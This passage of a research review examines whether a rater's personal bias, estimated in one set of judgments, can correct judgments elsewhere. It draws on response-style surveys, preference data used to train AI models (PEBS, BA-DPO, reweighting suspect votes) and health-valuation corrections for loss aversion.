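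Their calculations show what could happen under assumed numbers. If 20% of votes come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, the overall share of votes for it rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the log-odds. Training can magnify this, because the ideal trained model multiplies the odds of producing the favored answer by

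$$e^{0.12/\lambda}$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple. The formula is standard, but nobody has measured the 20% or the 15 points.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that will run 200 prompts through three versions of an AI model from successive stages of training. It will test whether their measures of validating language work. They acknowledge that it can't show whether strained annotators caused any differences. To test that, they would need companies' records of individual annotators and a way to separate the effects of distressing material from changes in the tasks.

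A company could do this by randomizing when each annotator sees distressing material and comparing their votes afterward with their votes on similar answers at other times. This would detect a shift even if everyone shifted in the same direction, which comparing annotators with one another would miss. It would not detect strain that was already there when the session began.

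## Evidence from people who rated many items, including AI answers

Framing tests usually have 5 to 14 pairs of questions, which makes each person's score unreliable. Consumer surveys, art-rating projects and AI training datasets often contain far more judgments from each person.

A habit estimated from such data can transfer in three ways. It may predict how the same person judges new items of the same kind, such as more history essays, and most of the evidence concerns this case. It may help to predict or correct the judgments of new people. Or it may carry over to a new domain, such as lab reports, which is what the exam board needs.

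### Response styles across topics and years

Some people agree with almost any statement in a survey, and others stick to the ends or the middle of the scale. Psychologists call these habits *response styles*. Like an examiner's leniency, they shift ratings whatever the topic.

To find out how long these habits last, Weijters (2006, *Response Styles in Consumer Research*) gave 604 Belgians two online questionnaires a year apart. People rated their agreement with 52 statements in the first and 112 different ones in the second, all on a seven-point scale. Weijters drew the statements at random from handbooks of marketing and psychology scales, so they had little in common. Someone who agreed with most of them was probably doing so out of habit rather than opinion.

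| Response style | Share of variation that was stable over the year | Reliability of the first score | Correlation needed for copying to beat the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme answers | 58% | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint answers | 57% | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Agreeing | 49% | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Disagreeing | 44% | 0.78 | 0.64 |

A stable share of 58% means that people's true tendencies in the two years correlated at about 0.58. The reliabilities are based on how closely the three parts of the first questionnaire agreed, and the last column applies the 1/(2*L*) rule for copying a raw estimate. Copying a person's score from the first year would beat using the average for only one style, extreme answers, and only slightly. Partial pooling would help with all four styles, removing 15% to 30% of the variance between people.

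Age, sex and education explained less than 10% of the stable part of any style, so the board couldn't replace a personal measurement with a few facts about the examiner. *The Stability of Individual Response Styles* (Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert, 2010) reported the same pattern. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016) found that, in a German panel, between 49% and 59% of the variation in extreme answering and agreeing was stable on average. The stable share was about as large after eight years as after one, which suggests that people have a lasting style plus a part that changes within a year.

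These are some of the field's best results for transfer, but they overstate how well a style would carry over from history to lab reports. Each questionnaire mixed many topics, so habits specific to one topic averaged out. A style measured on a single topic would probably predict another topic less well. However, *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* cites research that found that response styles are consistent across the traits a questionnaire measures, which is closer to what the board needs.

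*The individual consistency of acquiescence and extreme response style in self-report questionnaires* found that, even within one questionnaire, people's tendencies to agree and to give extreme answers were "largely but not completely consistent". A person's style in one part also depended somewhat on their style in the part just before. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different Styles, Different Times*, cite experiments in which mental load made people agree more, and others in which a new response format strengthened or weakened response styles. If Ana marks history out of 100 and lab reports on a five-point scale, her style may differ because of the scales alone.

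There is less evidence about examiners. Most of Uto's ten essay raters kept a similar severity over four days, but they marked only one set of essays, so the result isn't evidence that severity carries over between subjects.

### Taste in art, fashion and landscapes

Higashi compared how the same 129 people rated art, fashion and landscapes. The statistical model describes each image by eight numbers and each person by the weight they give to each number. A person can follow the average rater closely or loosely, and can also go against a shared taste, for example by preferring abstract art when most people prefer figurative art.

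| Personal measure | Correlation between domains |
|---|---|
| How well the model predicts the person's ratings | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| How closely the person's weights match the average rater's | 0.19 to 0.29 |
| How far the person goes against a shared direction of taste | At most 0.17 in size |

An examiner whose history marks are typical is therefore slightly more likely than others to give typical marks to lab reports. But to correct Ana's marks, the board has to know in which direction they differ from other examiners', and Higashi found no sign that this direction carries over from one subject to another.

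The last row is weaker evidence than it appears. The raters were university students in Japan and China, and they rarely went against the majority. Their weights pointed away from the average rater's in 3.1% of cases for art, 0.8% for landscapes and none for fashion. In another sample, which rated a larger set of artworks, the figure was 9.6%. When people hardly differ, it's difficult to detect whether their differences persist. The model also described the fashion and landscape images poorly, which adds noise. If half the variation in each score were noise, a measured correlation of 0.17 would correspond to a true one of 0.34, and the range for closeness to the average would become 0.38 to 0.58.

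Pairs of people with similar tastes in one domain tended to have similar tastes in the others, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.46. This result may be less hopeful than it first seems, because closeness to the average alone could explain it, since two conventional raters will resemble each other in every domain.

Transfer to new items worked much better. In the larger art dataset, Higashi trained the model on some raters and then estimated a new rater's weights from 100 of their ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.55, compared with 0.43 for a model that treats everyone alike. Twenty ratings gave about three quarters of that gain, and the gains were equally large for artworks that were not in the model's training data. For the attractiveness of faces, where people agree more, 20 ratings raised the correlation by only about 0.03.

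Ratings of smells gave no clear gain, although people seemed to differ a great deal. After Higashi removed each rater's average and each smell's average, 68% of the variation remained. Most of this remainder was noise rather than personal taste, since it correlated at only 0.31 between the first and second times people smelled the same substance.

All of these results mix taste with bias. Liking abstract art is not a mistake, and the data contain no anchor that could show whether something irrelevant also influenced the raters.

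### Personal baselines in ratings of AI answers

Raj tested partial pooling on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. A reward model trained on everyone's choices first gave each answer a score. Raj's method, PEBS, then fitted a line for each of 1,394 raters:

$$\text{predicted rating} = \text{slope} \times \text{model score} + \text{offset}$$

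The offset is how generously the person rates overall, and the slope is how strongly their ratings respond to differences between answers. PEBS shrinks both toward the average rater's values, with the usual shrinkage weight. Raj checked the predictions on ratings the method had not used.

| Method | Typical error, in points | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.13 | +6.3% |
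| One line for everyone | 25.52 | None |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Partially pooled lines (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the gain came from the offsets. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. PEBS therefore helps mainly by estimating how generous or strict each person is. Demographics predict the offset poorly. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender was clearly related to it, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation.

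The 8.58% gain comes from holding out ratings at random, so a rater's other ratings from the same conversation often helped set their line. When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain fell to 5.88%. Holding out the latest fifth of the ratings gave 7.55%. So part of what looks like a personal baseline seems to come from the conversation, perhaps from its topic or the rater's mood that day. The held-out conversations still came from the same dataset and task, so this tests new items but only loosely tests new topics.

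Raj also compared PEBS with P-GenRM, a method that sorts raters into types it has learned from the data. In a test that held out whole conversations, P-GenRM reduced the error by 8.13% and PEBS reduced it by 5.88%. Data from Paun and colleagues' game players had already shown that a single average can be a poor starting point when raters fall into distinct groups.

PEBS did worse than one common line for everyone when it had about three ratings from a person, but better from five onward. Without pooling, a separate line for each person needed 20 ratings to do as well as the common line. Raj recommends using the common line until a person has given five ratings.

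A few ratings are barely enough because individual ratings are noisy. They scatter around the common line by about 23.5 points, while offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points across raters. With five ratings, the shrinkage formula gives a person's own offset about half the weight, and with 20 it gives about 80%. Correct weights wouldn't make predictions worse on average, even with three ratings. The poor result with three ratings probably comes from estimating the weights, since three points give very little information about how far to trust a line drawn through them.

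Partial pooling also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, though it improved them for 71.9%. Raj recommends checking raters from small groups separately if decisions depend on unusual people, because the method pulls its estimates for raters with little data most strongly toward the majority.

The same procedure reduced the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. On MultiPref, where annotators compare two answers on a five-point scale, the reduction was only 0.47%, although Raj's formula had predicted about 18%. Raj attributes the shortfall to the formula's assumption that ratings follow bell curves. Both tests repeat the method on other datasets, and they don't show that a person's offset for chatbot answers would help interpret that person's ratings of harm.

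### Why rescaling can't change which answer wins

Raj proved that PEBS cannot change which of two answers scores higher, as long as the slope is positive. As with any examiner's offset and scale, the offset cancels and a positive slope keeps the order. On PRISM, the model picked the answer that the person had rated higher in 68.34% of pairs, both with and without the personal lines.

The condition doesn't always hold. If someone's ratings tend to fall as the model's scores rise, their fitted slope can stay negative even after shrinkage, which reverses the order. This happened for one of the 1,394 raters, and only slightly.

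When people only choose between two answers, a personal slope can still change how confidently we predict their choice. If the common line gives answer A a 60% chance of being chosen, doubling the slope raises that to 69% and halving it lowers it to 55%, but no positive slope takes it below 50%. On PRISM, PEBS improved a standard measure of how well predicted probabilities fit people's choices by 5.7%. A minority of raters accounted for the improvement, and the typical pair hardly changed.

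This limits how useful the evidence on response styles is to the exam board. Leniency and extreme answering persist well, but leniency works like an offset and extreme answering like a slope. Borrowing estimates of them can therefore help the board interpret a single mark from Ana, but not choose between two lab reports.

In another experiment, Raj relabeled pairs of answers using the corrected scores and trained new AI models on the new labels. Accuracy in predicting the choices of people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. The personal correction may not explain the gain, because Raj proves that a rater's corrected scores give a pair the same label as the uncorrected scores would. The gain may instead come from replacing human labels with the reward model's.

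### Training AI models on bias-adjusted votes

BA-DPO, the method that Ferrara and colleagues tested, can change which answer wins because it estimates each annotator's bias toward a declared feature, such as length. It learns this bias while training an AI model on the votes, and gives less weight to votes that match the bias and more to votes that go against it. At the start of training, ordinary methods give every vote a weight of 0.5. If an annotator leans toward long answers by 1 in log-odds, BA-DPO gives their votes for long answers a weight of 0.27 and their votes for short ones 0.73.

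The first experiment used 60 simulated annotators, so the true biases were known. They voted on pairs of answers, many of which were signed with names typical of women or men and of Black or white people. On average the annotators leaned toward both women's names and Black names by about 1 in log-odds, but a third of them belonged to a group that mostly leaned against Black names. After ordinary training, the AI models put a probability of 96% to 99% on the favored names, up from about half. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of this shift.

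It also recovered the individual biases, with estimates that correlated at 0.95 with the true biases about gender and at 0.98 with those about race. With the smaller AI model, personal estimates predicted 75% of held-out votes on pairs where the names differed by race, while a single bias shared by everyone predicted 65%. For the group that leaned the other way, the shared bias predicted no better than chance.

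Yet the personal estimates made almost no difference to the trained AI models. Their use of the favored names differed by only about one percentage point when BA-DPO used personal biases instead of one shared number. An AI model has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can learn only the part of the bias that annotators share. A developer who wants one unbiased model may therefore not need personal parameters, though they are still necessary for correcting an individual's judgments.

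When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the gender bias in the same experiment, and not the race bias, BA-DPO removed just 28% of the gender shift and almost none of the race shift. The AI model concentrated on names typical of Black women, so the undeclared preference about race also kept much of the gender shift in place. If Ana likes both long and neatly formatted reports, and long reports are often neat, correcting only for length could fail in a similar way.

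These conditions favor the method, because the simulated annotators voted exactly as it assumes. The second experiment used MultiPref, which has 30,847 votes from 227 real annotators. Ferrara and colleagues counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. Long answers won 73% of their comparisons. The results below are for the smaller of their two main AI models.

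| Training method | Tokens added to the average answer | Advantage in predicting votes when lengths differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 0.13 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 53 | 0.02 |
| BA-DPO, shared bias plus personal deviations | 47 | 0.00 |
| Fixed penalty on length | 22 | −0.04 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length, and did the same with a larger AI model. Nobody knows how much of that length was useful, so removing more isn't necessarily better. The last column is meant to get around this problem. A model that has learned the annotators' liking for length will predict their votes better when the two answers differ in length than when they don't. This advantage nearly vanished under BA-DPO and turned negative under the fixed penalty, which means that model had started to favor short answers. Even an advantage of zero doesn't prove that the training removed bias rather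 than a real preference for fuller answers, because we can't distinguish the two from votes alone.

Both experiments tested new items with the same annotators, but neither estimated a bias on one kind of question and applied it to another. MultiPref could support such a test if someone sorted its questions by topic. The average annotator cast about 136 votes, about 80 of them on pairs of answers that differed in length. Splitting these 80 between two topics would leave about 40 in each. If annotators' true leans have a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the examiners' case, the reliability in each topic would be about 0.4. With 227 annotators, we could then estimate the correlation between their leans in the two topics to within about 0.3. That is imprecise, but enough to tell 0.1 from 0.8. The test wouldn't need an anchor, because a correlation across people depends only on the differences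 between them. However, it wouldn't show how much of those differences was bias rather than taste.

### Giving suspect votes less weight

Another approach is to look for signs of bias in each judgment instead of estimating a bias for each person. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had an AI judge estimate the probability *D* that a cognitive bias explained a vote. They then multiplied the difference in value between the two answers by

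$$\beta = \text{logistic}\big(k\,(\theta - D)\big)$$

in the formula for the chance of each choice. Here θ is the level of suspicion at which a vote starts to lose influence, and *k* controls how sharply it does so. With a θ of 0.5 and a *k* of 10, for example, a vote with a *D* of 0.2 has a β of 0.95, and one with a *D* of 0.8 has a β of only 0.05, so it teaches the reward model almost nothing.

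How much the method distrusts a vote depends on which answer the person chose. If a question tempts most people into a mistake and someone avoids it, their vote still counts fully. An earlier approach that distrusted every vote on a difficult question would have discarded this information.

Horter and colleagues used questions designed to trigger known biases, each with one right answer and one that a biased person would choose. They simulated votes on the answers, and the biased answer won at least half the time. The main dataset covered 29 biases, and the base AI model answered 42.4% of the dataset's test questions correctly before further training.

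| Share of votes for the biased answer | Correct after ordinary training | Correct after reducing the weight of suspect votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3/4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5/6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Ordinary training made the AI model repeat the majority's errors, while training on the reweighted votes improved it. The gain depended on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four on which the judge was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point.

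The method also needed questions with known answers. The judge was systematically wrong on some biases, so the researchers used 20 such questions per bias to find these cases and reverse its verdicts. They also used known answers to choose *k* and θ. For matters of taste, no such answers exist. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, and they defend the method only for biases that psychologists have studied for a long time.

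Most of the tests used new questions from the same dataset. In one small test of transfer, the researchers trained an AI model on part of a separate collection of only 205 questions, then gave it 100 questions about anchoring from the main dataset. It answered 44.3% correctly, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model, so the training carried over to a differently built set of questions about the same bias. The test measured the AI model's skill at avoiding a mistake and didn't involve any real person's bias.

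Reducing a vote's weight is also a poor way to correct someone who has cast only a few. If two of Ana's five lab verdicts look suspect, reducing their weight would leave the board with little more than three, whereas subtracting her bias keeps all five. The weights also have to match the strength of the bias, so the board would have to measure it anyway. If Ana chooses the longer of two equally good reports 62% of the time, her votes balance out only if each vote for a longer report counts about 0.61 times as much as a vote for a shorter one.

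### Ratings that reflect no stable preference

All these methods assume that people have a preference, which bias distorts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have none. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. These answers are called *non-attitudes*. In other cases people have relevant values but form a judgment on the spot, and their answer depends on which consideration comes to mind.

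Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had contradicted themselves in PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical material twice. In 136 of these (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange of hellos between a user and a chatbot three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers then examined 44 contradictions in which the prompt, answer and AI model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as judgments made on the spot and four as errors such as misreading. Only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled preference. These proportions describe contradictions, not ratings in general, and they depend on the researchers' own view of which material gives people a reason to care.

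PluriHarms compared people's harm ratings for requests that meant the same thing but used different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request. A single large difference could reflect a bias toward certain wordings or just noise. Three pairs of equivalent requests are too few to tell whether the same people are consistently sensitive to wording.

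Inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random error that averages out. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings could be a ceiling effect, though, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't use them to screen annotators in advance.

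The study tests whether people give consistent judgments on the same or very similar items, which is an easier standard to meet than having biases that transfer to a new domain. When their judgments are inconsistent, there is no stable judgment for a bias estimate from another domain to recover. Subtracting 0.5 from Ana's log-odds still produces a new number, even if she would have given a different verdict the next day.

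Consistency isn't enough to establish a bias either. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that meaning consistently for years. A model that assumes they share one set of values would treat the difference as a stable personal bias. If Ana favors long lab reports because she thinks the marking scheme rewards a full account of the method, the board should clarify the scheme before it corrects her marks.

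## Trials of personal correction in health valuation and forecasting

Health economists have already tried the kind of correction the exam board is considering. They measure how strongly people dislike losses, or how much less they value later years than earlier ones, and use each person's result to correct the few values that person gave to states of health. Governments use such values to decide which treatments to pay for, so a bias in them can move money from one group of patients to another.

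### Time trade-off and standard gamble

Economists measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They multiply each year of life by a weight for the person's health that year, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as being dead. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *The Corrective Approach*, describe two common ways of finding the weights.

In a *time trade-off*, an interviewer offers a choice between 10 years in impaired health and a shorter time in full health, and varies the shorter time until the person has no preference. Someone who finds 8 healthy years as good as 10 years with back pain gives back pain a weight of 0.8. In a *standard gamble*, the person chooses between living with back pain for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills them immediately. If they would accept up to a 10% risk of death, the weight is 0.9.

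The standard gamble usually gives higher weights than the time trade-off for the same health state. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities*, attributed the gap to biases that affect the two methods differently. *Loss aversion*, the tendency to count a loss more heavily than an equal gain, raises both weights because both methods ask people to give up or risk years of life for better health. People also tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, which mostly raises the standard gamble's weights and does not affect the time trade-off's. If later years matter less to someone than earlier ones, their time trade-off weights are too low.

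### The correction for loss aversion

Suppose someone thinks of the ten impaired years as what they already have. Swapping them for *T* healthy years improves their health during those *T* years, but costs them the rest of the ten. Let *H* be the true weight of the impaired state, *L*(*T*) the value of living for *T* years, and *k* the number of times more that a loss counts than an equal gain. When the person has no preference, the gain equals the loss:

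$$(1 - H)\,L(T) = k\,H\,\big(L(10) - L(T)\big)$$

Solving for *H* gives the formula that Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, apply to each person:

$$H = \frac{L(T)}{k\,L(10) + (1 - k)\,L(T)}$$

If every year is worth the same, *L*(*T*) equals *T*. The person who accepts 8 healthy years then has a weight of 0.80 without correction (*k* = 1). The weight falls to 8/(20 − 8), or 0.67, with a *k* of 2, and to 0.51 with a *k* of 3.8.

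This turns out to be the same operation as subtracting Ana's lean toward length. With equally valuable years, the formula becomes

$$\ln\frac{H}{1-H} = \ln\frac{T}{10-T} - \ln k$$

so the correction takes ln *k* off the log-odds of the weight. That is 0.69 for a *k* of 2 and 1.34 for a *k* of 3.8, much larger than the 0.5 the board would subtract for Ana. As with her choices, the correction hardly affects values near the top of the scale. A *k* of 2 lowers a weight of 0.98 only to 0.96.

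The value a person places on life duration can have the opposite effect and raise the weight. Suppose *L*(*T*) is *T* to the power 0.8, which makes later years count for less. Eight years are then worth 84% of ten, so the weight rises to 0.84. Correcting for loss aversion with a *k* of 2 then lowers it to 0.72. In the 2022 trial, Lipman and colleagues measured this curve by asking people when they would prefer to be ill. If someone finds being healthy for the first 8 of 20 years as good as being healthy for the last 12, they value those 8 years as much as the 12.

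### How errors in *k* spread

The same trial measured *k* with three linked questions about gambles on length of life. In an example from the paper, a person who expects to live ten more years would accept an even chance of gaining five years or losing three, but would refuse if the loss were any larger. The person also considers an even chance of gaining five years (otherwise no change) as good as gaining two for certain, and an even chance of losing three years as bad as losing one for certain. Dividing the certain gain by the certain loss gives a *k* of 2.

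If the last answer had been half a year rather than one, *k* would have been 4. If it had been a year and a half, *k* would have been 1.33. The person's 8 healthy years would then give a weight of 0.50 or 0.75 instead of 0.67, so a slip of six months in a hypothetical question about dying early matters a great deal. For small errors, the change in the weight is roughly

$$-H(1-H) \times \text{proportional error in } k$$

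which is largest for weights near 0.5.

People's measured *k* varied widely in this trial, from 1.29 to 3.42 for the middle half of participants. Across that range, the corrected weight for the 8-year answer falls from 0.76 to 0.54. Some of the variation in *k* must be noise. Lipman and colleagues measured *k* twice, once for people imagining ten more years of life and once for twenty, and classified each person as loss averse, neutral or gain seeking each time. The two classifications matched for 75% of people, compared with about 60% expected by chance. Sorting people into three categories is a crude test of consistency, but this agreement is low for two nearly identical sets of questions asked in one interview.

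Partial pooling would limit the damage. Suppose the reliability of ln *k* is 0.4 and the typical *k* is 2. For someone with a measured *k* of 8, the shrunken estimate is about 3.5, which gives a weight of 0.53 for the 8-year answer, compared with 0.33 using the raw *k*. The health trials instead used either a figure for the whole group or each person's raw estimate.

### Corrections with group averages

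Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, applied published group-level estimates of loss aversion and probability distortion to two kinds of question that should give the same values but don't. In one, people state the probability that would make a gamble as good as a certain outcome. In the other, they state the certain outcome that would be as good as a given gamble. The correction removed the discrepancy.

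van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, used the same approach for the standard gamble. If *p* is the lowest chance of a cure that the person would accept, the corrected weight is

$$H = \frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p) + k\,w^-(1-p)}$$

where *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ are the weights that people give to the probabilities of gains and losses. With the standard parameters, which include a *k* of 2.25 from research on money, a 90% chance of a cure counts as 0.71 and a 10% chance of death as 0.17. A weight of 0.90 therefore falls to 0.65.

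Van Osch and colleagues applied a personal correction to the time trade-off. Participants valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis in one session and, in another two weeks apart, answered seven gambles on length of life that showed how each of them valued later years. Across the 43 people analyzed, the correction made no significant difference to the average weights. The average could hide changes for individuals, because corrections for the 65% of participants who avoided risk in the gambles ran in the opposite direction to those for the 25% who sought it.

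The corrected standard gamble weights depended on what the researchers assumed about people's starting point. If people see even death as a gain of zero, loss aversion drops out of the formula, and the corrected weights come close to those from the time trade-off. If people start from the impaired state, the corrected weights fall well below the time trade-off weights. Agreement between the methods favors the first assumption, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Van Osch and colleagues preferred the second assumption on theoretical grounds, because the interview asked people to imagine already being in the impaired state, and they concluded that the time trade-off is itself biased upward.

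How well the correction works also seems to depend on the form of the question. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) had 65 students value two health states by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. Prospect theory, which underlies these corrections, explained the answers better than the standard theory when students compared a certain outcome with a gamble, but not when they compared two gambles.

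*Time preference bias in Time Trade Off* gives a reason to prefer personal discount rates to standard ones. It corrected people's answers for how much they discount later years, then tested whether they would give up the same share of their remaining life regardless of its length. The share was constant in the uncorrected answers and in those corrected with each person's own rate, but not in those corrected with standard rates. Personal rates therefore avoided adding an inconsistency, but the test couldn't show that they improved the answers, because the uncorrected answers had also passed.

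### Personal correction of both methods

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, were the first to correct both methods for all three distortions at once, person by person. They analyzed data from 97 of the 99 business students who took part. In about 55 minutes, each student valued three mild to moderate health states by both methods and answered a long series of questions about gambles on length of life. The median *k* was 2.

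The codes in the table give the severity of problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, in that order, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

| State of health | Time trade-off, uncorrected | Standard gamble, uncorrected | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 31221 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 32341 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

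When the researchers fitted flexible curves to each student's answers, the gap between the methods shrank by 70% to 86% and was no longer significant. A gap of about 0.1 remained when they used a standard formula instead.

In their policy paper from the same year, Lipman and colleagues worry that such convergence may be an artifact, because a correction that squeezes all the weights into a narrow range will bring any two methods closer together. Squeezing seems to explain only part of the result, since the distance between the averages for the best and worst states shrank by about 20%, much less than the gap between the methods did.

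The level of the corrected weights is harder to defend. State 21211 means slight problems with walking and usual activities, and its official Dutch weight is 0.88. After correction, the students' answers imply that two years with these problems are worth about as much as one year in full health. Some people may feel this way, but it is an odd average for healthy students.

Such a change would affect funding decisions. Lipman and colleagues imagine a treatment that costs €20,000 a year and keeps patients with state 31221 in full health for 30 years. With the uncorrected weights, it costs €50,632 per QALY by the time trade-off and €68,027 by the standard gamble. With the corrected weights, both figures are about €36,000. A government that pays up to €40,000 per QALY would therefore fund the treatment only if it used the corrected weights.

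### Asking people whether the correction fits

Agreement between two methods is indirect evidence. Two later trials asked the participants themselves.

For the 2022 trial, Lipman and colleagues recruited 150 members of the Dutch public, and 147 completed the interview. Each valued six health states, some so severe that many people consider them worse than death. After the questions about gambles and timing, the interviewer explained what the weights are for, showed participants the uncorrected weights from their own answers, and let them raise or lower any weight.

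Values below zero need a different task. The person compares some number of healthy years with ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state. Someone who would settle for 5 healthy years to avoid the bad state gives it a weight of (5 − 10)/10, or −0.5. The correction for loss aversion depends on the person's starting point. If they start from ten healthy years, they experience the five missing years as a loss, and the weight becomes −0.5*k*, which has no lower limit. If they start from twenty years, *k* affects both sides equally and cancels out. The researchers had no way to tell which starting point was right, so they calculated the weights both ways.

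| State of health | Uncorrected | Revised by the participants | Corrected, with *k* canceling below zero | Corrected, with *k* applied below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11211 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 13313 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 35332 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 22434 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.32 |
| 24443 | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.47 | −1.88 |
| 55555 | −0.68 | −0.72 | −0.94 | −3.41 |

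The last column shows how unreliable a raw personal estimate can be. A few people with a very large *k* can lower the average, and the standard deviation for the worst state was 7.79 on a scale where full health is 1.

Depending on the weight, between 38% and 69% of people left it unchanged. Of the 453 changes people made, 326 (72%) were in the direction that their own correction predicted, which supports the idea that the uncorrected weights are biased. But for all six states, the average uncorrected weight was closer to the participants' revised average than either corrected average was. Lipman and colleagues suspect that the formulas overcorrect.

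The comparison favors the uncorrected weights, because people saw those first and may have adjusted them too little. The slider also stopped at −1, so nobody could endorse a weight of −3. Showing the uncorrected weights first could affect every row, but the slider's limit can't explain why the corrected weights for mild states were too low.

Richelshagen, Senn and colleagues (2023), in *The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off*, made the test more direct by showing people both their corrected and uncorrected weights. They interviewed 66 students in Germany about three health states, using the time trade-off, and measured each student's *k*, which had a median of 3.8. They assumed the same standard curve of life duration for everyone, which had only a small effect on the results. After an explanation of QALYs, each student saw the two weights for each state,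 chose the one that better matched their view, and then set their own weight on a slider.

| State of health | Uncorrected | Corrected | Set by the students | Students' change as a share of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 31231 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 40% |
| 33342 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 38% |

The students' own weights were lower than the uncorrected ones, as the theory predicts. Yet most students said the uncorrected weights fitted their preferences better. This majority was statistically significant only for the mildest state, so the students may have been about evenly divided on the other two. The paper states at one point that the corrected weights were closer to the students' own, but judging by the averages, the uncorrected weights were closer for every state.

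This is the best evidence in health valuation on the exam board's question, and it counts against applying a personal correction at full strength. The correction had the right sign but was far too large. Half of it would have given average weights of 0.70, 0.61 and 0.35. For the two worse states, these are closer to the students' own weights than the uncorrected weights are, but for the mildest state they are further away. No single fraction of the correction would have suited all three states.

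The overshoot has several possible causes. The measured *k* is noisy and was used without shrinkage. Some students may not have taken the impaired years as their starting point, in which case the formula corrects for a loss they never felt. Also, *k* was measured with gambles, whereas the time trade-off involves no risk, so part of what *k* measures may not affect the answers being corrected.

This test also has weaknesses. The students saw two suggested numbers before setting each weight, and they rated the states in a fixed order. Eleven gave answers that broke the method's assumptions, for example by valuing a worse state above a better one, although excluding them didn't change the results much. It is also hard to know what a weight of 0.6 feels like. People may be better at choosing between lives than at judging decimals, and if so, the slider is a poor benchmark. Still, two trials with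 different samples and procedures had results in the same direction.

### From certain outcomes to risky ones

The largest trial tested whether values carry over between questions with and without risk. In *A Feasible Estimation of a “Corrected” EQ-5D Social Tariff*, Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues analyzed interviews with 1,676 Spanish adults from 2009 and 2019. Each person valued two of 18 health states, first with either the ordinary time trade-off or a risky version of it, and later with the other. In the risky version, both the healthy and the impaired life come with a 50% chance of immediate death. For states better than death, that chance is the same on both sides, so it shouldn't affect the answer.

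Six further gambles measured how each person valued life duration and weighted a 50% chance. The researchers used these measurements to correct that person's weights, but did not correct for loss aversion. The two versions gave significantly different average weights for 14 of the 18 states before the correction and for 11 after it.

For states better than death, the correction could not have closed the gap, because it raises both answers to the same power. If someone accepts 8 healthy years in one version and 7 in the other, a power of 0.58 turns 0.80 and 0.70 into 0.88 and 0.81, which are closer but still different. So either another bias, such as loss aversion, causes the remaining gap, or people really value health differently when their life is at risk.

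With so many participants, even small differences are statistically significant. Among states with positive average weights, the largest gap after correction was 0.08, which is smaller than many of the corrections in the other trials. The gaps were much larger for the worst states (−0.77 against −0.42 for the very worst), but the questions for those states also differ between the two versions. For mild states, values carry over fairly well on average from certain to risky outcomes. The trial doesn't show how well one person's value in one version predicts their value in the other.

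### How far the estimates traveled

All of these trials are less ambitious than they might seem, because the bias estimates rarely left the subject of health.

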